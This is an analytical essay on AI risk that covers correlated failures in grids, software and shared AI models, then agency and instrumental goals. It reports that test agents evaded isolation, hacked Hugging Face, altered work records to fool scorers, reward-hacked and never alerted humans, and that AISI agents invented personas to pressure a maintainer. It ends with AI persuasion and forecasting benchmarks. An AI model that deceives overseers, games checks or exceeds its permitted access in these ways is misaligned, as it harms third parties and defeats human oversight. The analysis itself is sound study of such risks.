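Failures spread much more easily through an electricity grid. When a power line fails, its current moves to other lines, which may then overload and switch off too. Suppose ten identical lines each carry 80% of their capacity. If one fails and the other nine share its load equally, each will carry about 89%, which is safe. If the lines had been carrying 95%, each of the nine would rise to about 106%, and all of them would soon fail. With ten lines, the cascade starts when the original load is above 90%. So whether one failure brings down the rest depends on their spare capacity as well as on how they are connected.

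In August 2003 several power lines in Ohio failed after touching overgrown trees. Their load shifted to other lines and overloaded them, and the cascade cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. All the generators in an alternating-current grid turn in step, so a large disturbance affects every one of them. Most of Quebec kept its power because it exchanges electricity with its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which carry only as much as their operators set. Similar links connected India's southern grid to the rest of the country in July 2012, and it stayed on when the northern and eastern grids collapsed in an area with more than 600 million inhabitants.

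In an emergency, operators can also limit how far a failure spreads by cutting off some customers to save the rest, or by splitting a grid into sections that run separately. No power line joins Europe to North America, so a cascading failure cannot spread from one grid to the other. Most customers who lost power in the 2003 blackout had it back within two days.

### When identical systems fail together

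A gap between grids does not protect them if both already have the same fault. When one shared cause makes many units fail at once, engineers call it a *common-mode failure*. Suppose that each of 1,000 systems has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average ten will fail that day, whether or not the failures are related. But the chance that all 1,000 fail varies enormously with how closely the failures are linked.

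| How the failures are related | Average number of failures | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ |
| One in ten has a cause that all systems share | 10 | about 0.1% |
| All have the same cause | 10 | 1% |

If the systems are independent, the chance that 31 or more of them fail on the same day is below one in ten million. If they share every fault, they all fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99. An operator who had seen years of small daily failures would have learned little from them about a shared fault that had not yet appeared.

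Adding more backups does little to prevent total failure when the systems share a cause of failure. In the middle case, there is a 0.1% chance that the shared cause makes every system fail, and each system has about a 0.9% chance of failing on its own. The probability that two systems both fail is about 0.001 + 0.009², or 0.108%. With a thousand systems it is still 0.1%, so the 998 extra backups reduce the risk by less than a tenth.

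The security company CrowdStrike caused a failure of this kind on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon program runs deep inside Windows and uses frequently updated files to detect signs of an attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new file required the program to read 21 pieces of information when it had only 20. Trying to read the missing one crashed Windows. Earlier tests had not revealed the mistake because they accepted any value in the 21st place, so the program never had to read it. The software that checked new files was also designed for 21 pieces.

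CrowdStrike sent out the file without first trying it on a small group of customers, and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million computers crashed. This was under 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to hospitals, airlines and other large organizations. Apple computers running Falcon kept working because the file was only for Windows.

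After CrowdStrike withdrew the file, many of the computers that had already crashed kept restarting and crashing until a technician deleted it by hand. The company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records more than 97% of its Windows installations back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, close to the normal level. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages. If it had first sent this one to 1% of the computers that crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million.

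### A few models for everyone

In October 2025, OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and many other companies build their products on the same few AI models. A fault in one of these models may produce the same bad answer for a student in Lagos and an unconnected bank in Frankfurt.

The same problem affects AI systems that check one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that several AI agents built on one model can all fail on the same input, even if they never communicate. Suppose each of three checkers misses one dangerous mistake in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same mistake only one time in a thousand, but if they are copies with identical weaknesses, this will happen one time in ten.

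Using models from different companies protects less against shared errors than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions and other tasks. It looked only at cases where two models were both wrong, since good models will agree on right answers. On a question with four choices, two models picking wrong answers at random would pick the same one a third of the time. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had made them.

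Some of this agreement may be harmless. Certain wrong answers are tempting to people too, and when the official answer is wrong, good models should agree on a different one. But the models also have similar designs and training methods, and learn from much of the same text. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) adds that weaknesses can pass from a large model to the smaller ones that developers train on its output. If so, a trick that fools one model may fool many others.

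Competing models also depend on the same suppliers. In November 2025 an oversized configuration file disrupted Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, and for several hours many people could not reach either ChatGPT or its rival Claude. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips that AI systems need. If its factories stopped, AI companies would struggle to expand, but the chips they already had would keep working. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points to a similar dependence on common models and datasets, through which one flaw can spread to many products.

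### How much variety remains

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) gives some reasons to doubt that AI is making everything alike. It examined code from Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions. AI assistants had made the code more uniform in style, and far more programs started their random-number generators with 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. But programmers still solved the problems in varied ways. Programs that look alike may therefore fail differently, although according to the study, programs that look different may also share an approach.

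*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that a quick comparison with crops does not show that using one algorithm for every decision is bad. Its main examples are hiring, lending and criminal justice. Critics fear that if every employer uses the same program, an applicant it wrongly rejects will not find a job anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a single algorithm makes such exclusion more likely. Raghavan's view carries some weight because he and Jon Kleinberg helped start the debate in 2021 by showing that everyone can end up worse off when all employers adopt the same algorithm, even the most accurate one available.

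People and markets can also break up a consensus among AI systems. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which AI agents chose carriers for their goods. On the first day the agents' choices were extremely concentrated. How long this lasted depended on the market's rules, because prices, available capacity and ratings changed in response to the agents' choices. The study also cites experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when differing was better rewarded, while human players spread out. The market may therefore have to break up the concentration, because the models do not reliably do so themselves.

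A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once, which is impossible with crops or microbes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within a week. Recalling a faulty car takes far longer. But a company cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Quick withdrawal works only if somebody notices the fault in time. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers immediately, which made the fault obvious but also did the damage before the company could act. A fault that appears only in rare conditions could go unnoticed for years. Withdrawing a model also cuts off everyone who relies on it. If hospitals or power companies had no other way to work, switching off a dangerous model could make them all fail at once. To keep working, they would need an older version or a manual procedure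 that their staff still knew how to use.

### Whether coupling can bring ruin

Coupling affects how many places fail, but not how badly each one fails. A fault that reached all eight billion people and killed one in a million would kill 8,000, while a disaster that killed half the people in a single city of ten million would kill five million.

Coupling matters for recovery because people hit by a local disaster can get help from elsewhere. Other prefectures sent supplies to Fukushima, but a worldwide failure would leave no unaffected region to send help. Even then, people can often repair the damage themselves. The technicians who restored computers after the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024 still had electricity and food, and they knew which file to delete. The financial crisis of 2008, which Taleb and colleagues use as an example of a cascade, spread around the world and did lasting damage,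 but economies recovered from it.

A future failure could be much worse if AI ran electricity, payments and food deliveries everywhere and all of them stopped on the same day. Most people would probably survive if engineers could return to manual control within a few days, before supplies ran out. If nobody remembered how, or if the power stations could not start without the failed software, the shortages might last for months and kill enormous numbers of people. Even then, survivors would have farmland, tools and books, so the breakdown would not cause permanent collapse unless something also kept them from rebuilding.

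I therefore don't think global coupling alone makes AI a likely cause of ruin. It also doesn't set AI apart, since banks and ordinary software were already coupled across the world. Coupling could make AI more dangerous than electricity was in 1880, when a fault in one city's wires could not cause a blackout in another. But the usual result would be widespread harm that people could repair. CrowdStrike's faulty file, for example, did nothing to stop technicians from deleting it. Recovery would be much harder if the failed system also acted to prevent the repair.

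## Technology that pursues goals

A system that pursues a goal might resist repair or deletion if either would keep it from reaching the goal. *Agency* means pursuing a goal as circumstances change, including by working around obstacles. The American psychologist William James illustrated it in 1890 by comparing iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly, but if a wall is between them, he climbs it or finds another way round.

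James's comparison suggests testing whether a thing can reach the same end by new means when its usual means are blocked. The test does not depend on whether the thing has feelings or intentions. A thermostat barely passes, because it runs the heating for longer if a window is open but can do nothing if somebody unplugs the boiler. A dog that finds the kitchen door shut may go round through the garden. Agency comes in degrees, depending on how many kinds of obstacle a thing can get around.

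### Chance and search

In November 1940 a wind of about 40 miles an hour destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State. Its designers had not foreseen that a steady wind could make the deck twist more and more violently. The bridge stood for four months before the conditions that exposed this flaw arose by chance. Engineers then learned to test model bridges in wind tunnels. The fixes they found this way last because the wind does not search for another flaw when someone stiffens the deck.

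Rare weaknesses matter much more when something is searching for them. Only one in a million combinations opens a six-digit lock, so a child who spins the dials once will almost certainly fail. A thief who tries a new combination every second will open it within twelve days. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, he needs at most 60 tries, which take a minute.

Adding more barriers, the usual defence, also works less well against an intruder who searches for ways through. If each of three independent barriers fails by chance one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. But an intruder who can work on them one after another, with a 90% chance of getting through each, gets past all three 73% of the time. Extra barriers still slow him down and give people more chances to notice him. If each has an even chance of setting off an alarm, three of them will expose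 seven intruders in eight. But designers can no longer rely on records of how often each barrier has failed by accident.

### Reasons to avoid being switched off

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal would give a capable machine reasons to keep running, to gain resources and to stop people from changing its goal. Philosophers call such aims *instrumental* because they are means to something else. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people.

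Alex Turner and his colleagues gave a mathematical version of the argument in 2021. In a simple case, switching a machine off leads to one outcome, and leaving it on allows it to reach any of 99 others. If the machine's goal ranks the hundred outcomes at random, being switched off comes first only one time in a hundred, so staying on is better for 99% of possible goals. Having more money or computing power is useful for a similar reason, because it lets the machine reach more outcomes.

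The main criticism is that nobody picks a machine's goals at random. Most printed pages make sense even though most arrangements of letters are gibberish, because writers do not choose letters at random. Developers train their systems to do what people ask, and Turner later objected to treating his theorem as evidence about systems trained in this way. Defenders can reply that training is imprecise and may produce a goal slightly different from the one intended. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what training does rather than about most possible goals, so it needs evidence from trained systems.

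An agent's reason to resist being switched off can also be too weak to act on. An agent translating a document might have a 1% chance of being switched off before it finishes. Preventing this would raise its chance of success from 99% to 100%, but if the attempt carried a 5% risk that somebody would notice and cancel the job, its chance would fall to 95%. An agent with almost no chance of succeeding by permitted means has little to lose, so the same risk would deter it less.

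The argument at least meets the requirement of foresight. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really wanted, although no machine at the time had enough agency to make this an urgent problem.

### Torpedoes, bacteria and companies

A few earlier machines pursued goals in a narrow way, unlike electric wires, vaccines and reactors. In 1943 German submarines began firing torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers and turned when the ship turned. The Allies responded by towing noisemakers behind their ships, and the torpedoes followed the noise because they had no other way of finding the ship.

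Bacteria get around obstacles without any plan. If one cell in 100 million resists a drug, an infection of ten billion cells contains about a hundred survivors. The drug kills the rest, and the survivors multiply. Doctors can often prevent this by giving two unrelated drugs together. If resistance to each is equally rare, only one cell in 10¹⁶ will resist both, so the chance that the infection contains such a cell is about one in a million. The method works because evolution cannot prepare bacteria for a drug they have not encountered. An agent that can look ahead might work on the second obstacle before reaching the first.

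Companies and states pursue goals with much more foresight, and they also game tests. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and pollute less during it. About 11 million cars contained the software. States have done far more harm, and the danger of nuclear war comes largely from their pursuit of goals, not just from the bombs. But companies and states consist of people, who may refuse an order, talk to a journalist or quit. Vasili Arkhipov could argue with his captain aboard the submarine B-59 because the Soviet Union needed both men to carry out its policy.

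Agency in general is not new, but an AI system that could get around many kinds of obstacles would be unusual among technologies, because it could pursue a goal without needing people to agree at each step.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without open internet access. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity, in order to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents nevertheless found one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

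Three outside investigators, two from the testing organization METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

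During training in May, agents started using a shared store of software as a message board. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, after agents had overloaded it and gained control of it, and replaced it with an empty one. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving messages in the new store by a different method. These were new agents with no memory of the old board, but the research model had trained while such boards existed, so it may have learned to leave messages then.

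Most of the trouble came from tasks that the agents could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Some of them were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. When METR had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts.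 OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. OpenAI was not using the kind of scorer the agents expected, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the limits of their task. One wrote that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part, then proceeded. A few showed some restraint. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, which the agent that had proposed it then dropped. None of the agents alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered doing so.

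A conspiracy of 700 people would have been much harder to keep quiet. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would report it would be less than one in a thousand. But the agents were mostly copies of one model, so if one saw no reason to tell anyone, the others probably wouldn't either. Dissent often restrains companies and armies, but it may be much weaker in a large group of identical agents.

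Luck and outside intervention both helped to end the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then the agents had run code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI received the alert that led it to the cause only on 19 July. It stopped the tests the next day, and by 25 July it had stopped all use and training of the research model.

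People had missed earlier chances to intervene. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents in the same test, but those on call advised there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported several such warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

Both accounts have limits. OpenAI was investigating itself, and it could remove confidential information from METR's report. METR had six days to read more than a thousand very long records, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. METR warns that the model made errors and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. The number of agents and the course of the attack are better established than the agents' motives, because Hugging Face also traced the break-in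 in its own investigation.

### Other incidents in 2026

AISI, the British institute that tests advanced models, discovered a separate case on 28 July, after it had given seven models a security challenge in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. Some agents found and reused accounts that others had left behind, so the ten runs were not independent and these percentages are a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere.

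In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the volunteer in charge to approve the code. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The volunteer refused, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on somebody's vigilance.

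*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that the company had rated two of the four incidents critical but had taken months to discover and disclose them. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI denies that it has systematically neglected safety, and no court has yet tested the claim. These cases show that the July attack was not a one-off, but the rate of such incidents is unknown because nobody has published the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

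Some businesses have begun to plan for AI that pursues goals, rather than for a program that malfunctions. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes banks that limit how long their agents may work, deny them access to passwords and give them defined permissions, as they would an employee. None of the banks had experienced such a bypass themselves.

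### Lessons from the apes

A year before these incidents, twelve researchers at AISI itself warned against reading too much into such behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend, to attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape research attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they urged people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

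Two famous cases show how people can misread an ape's signs. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan, and some people thought she had invented a name for it. But she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, spent years teaching signs to another chimpanzee, Nim. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim had often copied signs his teachers had just made.

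The criticism applies to parts of the Hugging Face story. Agents wrote about "sacrifice" and "the collective", and some expressed delight at finding one another. Models learn to write from human texts, so such words are weak evidence of anything like loyalty or joy. An investigator who reads thousands of messages will also remember the strangest ones.

The agents' actions support the case for agency even if everything they wrote was imitation. When they lost one means of communicating, they found another, and they entered real servers belonging to a company that had not agreed to take part. OpenAI's comparisons between hard and easy tasks, and between shorter and longer runs, are also better evidence than anecdotes, although the company has not published enough data for others to check them fully.

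### Artificial conditions

A more practical objection is that the testers created the behaviour. They chose models that were unusually good at hacking, switched off the filters and set some tasks that nobody could solve. AISI also gave its agents internet access without telling them what they must not do there. OpenAI calls the July attack "an outlier scenario". It repeated the test with the instructions its customers' agents normally receive, and found that attempts to compromise other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviewed the agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

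These results are good evidence that ordinary use is safer than the tests. But a hundredfold fall still leaves a lot of risk if people use agents often enough. For example, if the failure rate falls from one run in ten in tests to one in a thousand in ordinary use, a million ordinary runs will produce about a thousand incidents. The people who most want an agent to attack computers will also try to remove its safeguards.

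Hopeless tasks also arise outside hacking tests. The first agent that OpenAI caught probing the software store, in May, was filling in a spreadsheet and needed documents from the internet that it could not access. Employees meet broken links and missing files every day, and most report the problem. AISI found that hard tasks and mistakes in its instructions made misconduct more likely but did not fully explain it, because some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

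Several facts count against a more cynical suspicion mentioned by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. Companies do gain from a reputation for powerful models, but AISI is a government body with no model to sell, Hugging Face was a victim, and OpenAI shut down a valuable research model and now faces a lawsuit. A stunt would also not explain why the attack went unnoticed for so long.

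### Goals that end with the task

The deeper disagreement is about what kind of goal the agents had. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". A commenter on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. On this view, the agents' goal was to get a passing score, and they had no further goal once the task ended.

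OpenAI's account of the training supports much of this. Its models had learned to earn rewards in unintended ways, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In one exercise an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set it. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and received its reward. Each such reward makes similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over part of the research model's training.

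The agents also helped one another, which the pursuit of their own scores doesn't explain. Some ran experiments that would probably make their own runs fail, so that agents with different tasks could use the results. Most of these agents had concluded that their own chances were already ruined, but at least one still had a large allowance of computing left. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training that rewarded agents for working together. If so, it carried over to a setting where nobody wanted it.

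This evidence only partly fits the argument from instrumental goals. The agents sought resources, and 66 of the 100 whose reasons METR classified showed a broad interest in passwords or shared equipment. But the volunteers accepted the end of their own runs rather than trying to avoid shutdown. This is consistent with the argument if they valued the success of the group, but then the argument can't be used to predict much until somebody knows what the agents value.

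Work toward a goal can also continue without any one agent pursuing it throughout. The agent that started the main board gave its notes to a new agent that had the same task and far more computing time, and the new agent then directed much of the group's work. After 13 July, later agents found the board and used methods that earlier ones had left there. Together, the agents kept a project going for longer than many of them ran. People could end the project by removing the board if they knew it existed.

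An agent with a lasting hostile aim would need to hide it from people, so the aim would be most likely to show in deception. The July agents put great effort into altering the records of their work, and about 7% of the records that METR examined contained small successful alterations. Their stated purpose was nearly always to fool the automatic scorer. METR found only rare, weak signs that the agents tried to avoid human notice, though it could not rule out that it had missed better-hidden attempts. AISI's agent did deceive real people, but it did so to solve its challenge, and AISI is unsure when the agent understood that they were real.

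In the autumn, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This case is the hardest to explain as the pursuit of a task. OpenAI suspects the behavior was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but says it is uncertain. A single unexplained act is too little evidence of a lasting aim, though it deserves more study than another case of cheating on a test.

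The incidents show that current AI agents pursue goals within their tasks, find new routes when people block the old ones, and sometimes knowingly do things that nobody authorized. They do not show that any agent has a stable aim hostile to people. Such an aim would have to appear across unrelated tasks, including ones where it earned no reward. The METR investigator who wrote the Planned Obsolescence post calls the July attack "a major warning shot", and it is one, because agents can cause serious damage without being hostile. But when Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents turned back to OpenAI's own systems, others noted that their passwords no longer worked, and one concluded that the server was probably overloaded and decided to wait.

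## Whether a machine could out-plan its overseers

The July agents seem not to have planned for a lockout by Hugging Face. A better planner might have expected the lockout and kept another way in, or behaved well until people could no longer stop it.

*Superhuman strategy* means planning against opponents better than the best humans or human organizations can. Earlier technologies either could not plan or planned less well than the people managing them. A reactor does not anticipate an inspection, and a microbe cannot prepare for a drug it has never encountered. People could therefore make mistakes, then study and correct them. A superhuman strategist might foresee the corrections and act before anyone made them. This concern predates today's AI. Alan Turing, citing Samuel Butler, suggested in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would eventually outstrip us and take control.

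To out-plan its overseers, a machine would need better judgment than theirs about what will work, enough information to apply that judgment, and the means to act. A machine might have one of these without the others. Even a brilliant general may march into a swamp if he has no maps, and a machine with good judgment could fail in the same way if it lacked information. The Morris worm could reach thousands of computers but had no judgment. A program that forecasts elections very well may have no way to influence one.

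### What a chess rating measures

Chess players measure strategic advantage with a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. When a player rated R1 meets one rated R2, the first player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R2 − R1)/400)).

When two players have equal ratings, the expected score E is ½. A 400-point rating lead makes the exponent −1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 91% of the available game points. Over a hundred games, that could mean 82 wins and 18 draws. An 800-point lead raises E to about 99%.

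Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human chess player in history, reached a peak rating of 2882. The best chess programs are rated about 3600, which implies that they would score more than 98% of the points against him. The comparison is rough because the programs earn their ratings mainly by playing one another.

Another measure of chess programs' lead over humans is the handicap humans need to overcome it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, one extra pawn was enough to put humans back ahead in 1997, when a computer first beat the world champion, but it now takes about 2.4 pawns. Skill can therefore make up for having somewhat fewer resources, but only up to a point, since no program can win with only a king.

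Chess suits computers in ways that politics and war do not. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and every game ends with a clear result, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. Programs have also beaten professional poker players since 2017, even though poker players cannot see each other's cards, so hidden information alone does not protect people. But poker also has fixed rules and unlimited practice games. A government in conflict with a machine could bring in allies halfway through or cut off the electricity, and neither side could replay the conflict to see what would have worked.

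### A prediction from 2025

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to behave like a normal technology, doubt that many real tasks leave as much room to outperform humans as chess does. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would not "be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

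Their reason is that elections and arguments depend partly on chance, so some error is unavoidable, and they think trained people already do about as well as chance allows. A narrow win for AI would not refute them, because they do not say how large a lead would count as meaningful and admit that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as impatience.

### Debaters and fundraisers

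*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of AI persuasion. It covers four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. The study appeared in June, with a follow-up survey from September added later.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

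The human side included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom had been world champions. They chose the ten proposals they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average gain in agreement over the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
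| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | 13 to 14 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They learned to use more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

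The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

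Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted that machines are faster than people, but thought speed was irrelevant to most tasks. Speed mattered a great deal in typed argument. The result also suggests that champion debaters were not close to the limit of persuasion, which weakens the reasoning behind the prediction.

The prediction has not been refuted, because changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. The fourth experiment was a closer test. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test with £20, because people often give to charity willingly. Nobody has properly tested whether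 AI is better than trained people at getting others to do something harmful to themselves. An ethics committee would be unlikely to allow such a test, so evidence may come from cases of fraud instead.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. This fading matters if a machine's plan depends on lasting support, but much less if the plan only requires somebody to approve one request.

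### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and to AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot.

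ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving machines with a fixed human record. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts that autumn.

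Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where the current price already gives a probability. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price shown to them. A program that repeated the price could therefore have done about as well as the best forecasters, so scores on these questions are weak evidence of anyone's judgment.

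Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September bots took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters, and one cup is a small sample.

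At the end of 2026, the forecasting half of the prediction still holds, but only barely. The best bots score about as well as trained people without meaningfully outperforming them. The Metaculus questions cover business and science as well as geopolitics, so they fit the prediction only loosely. The bots' scores should now level off near the professionals' if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about unavoidable error, and should soon pull clearly ahead if they are wrong.

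In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will go well beyond the best humans. He made three rough guesses at the limit of AI forecasting by imagining that AI would improve on top forecasters as much as earlier advances had improved on what came before them. If a market run by very good forecasters gave a 50% chance to events that later happened, he guesses the best possible AI would have given them 54%, 56% or 62% on average.

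Even the lowest figure would be a useful advantage. A forecaster that gave its favoured outcome a 64% chance, and was right 64% of the time, would assign an average probability of about 54% (0.64² + 0.36²) to what actually happened. It would have a 36% chance of being wrong in any single crisis, but it would almost certainly come out ahead over hundreds of separate decisions, such as trades.

A strategist also needs *conditional* forecasts, which these tournaments mostly leave out. To choose between actions, a planner must answer many questions like what will happen if somebody leaks a certain document, not just who will win an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was improving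 but still behind top superforecasters. Long-term forecasts are also largely untested, because researchers would have to wait years for the answers.

AI may have an advantage once it can answer conditional questions well. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which a program can easily work through but a committee cannot. The institute is using a version of the strategy game Civilization to test this, because researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

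In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen says he thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than a person's, but that it makes up for this by doing a week of research in half an hour. One bot read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. If he is right, AI's advantage in forecasting, much like its advantage in persuasion, comes from handling more information than people can. Overseers could then protect themselves partly by controlling what it can read.

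### What better planning cannot do

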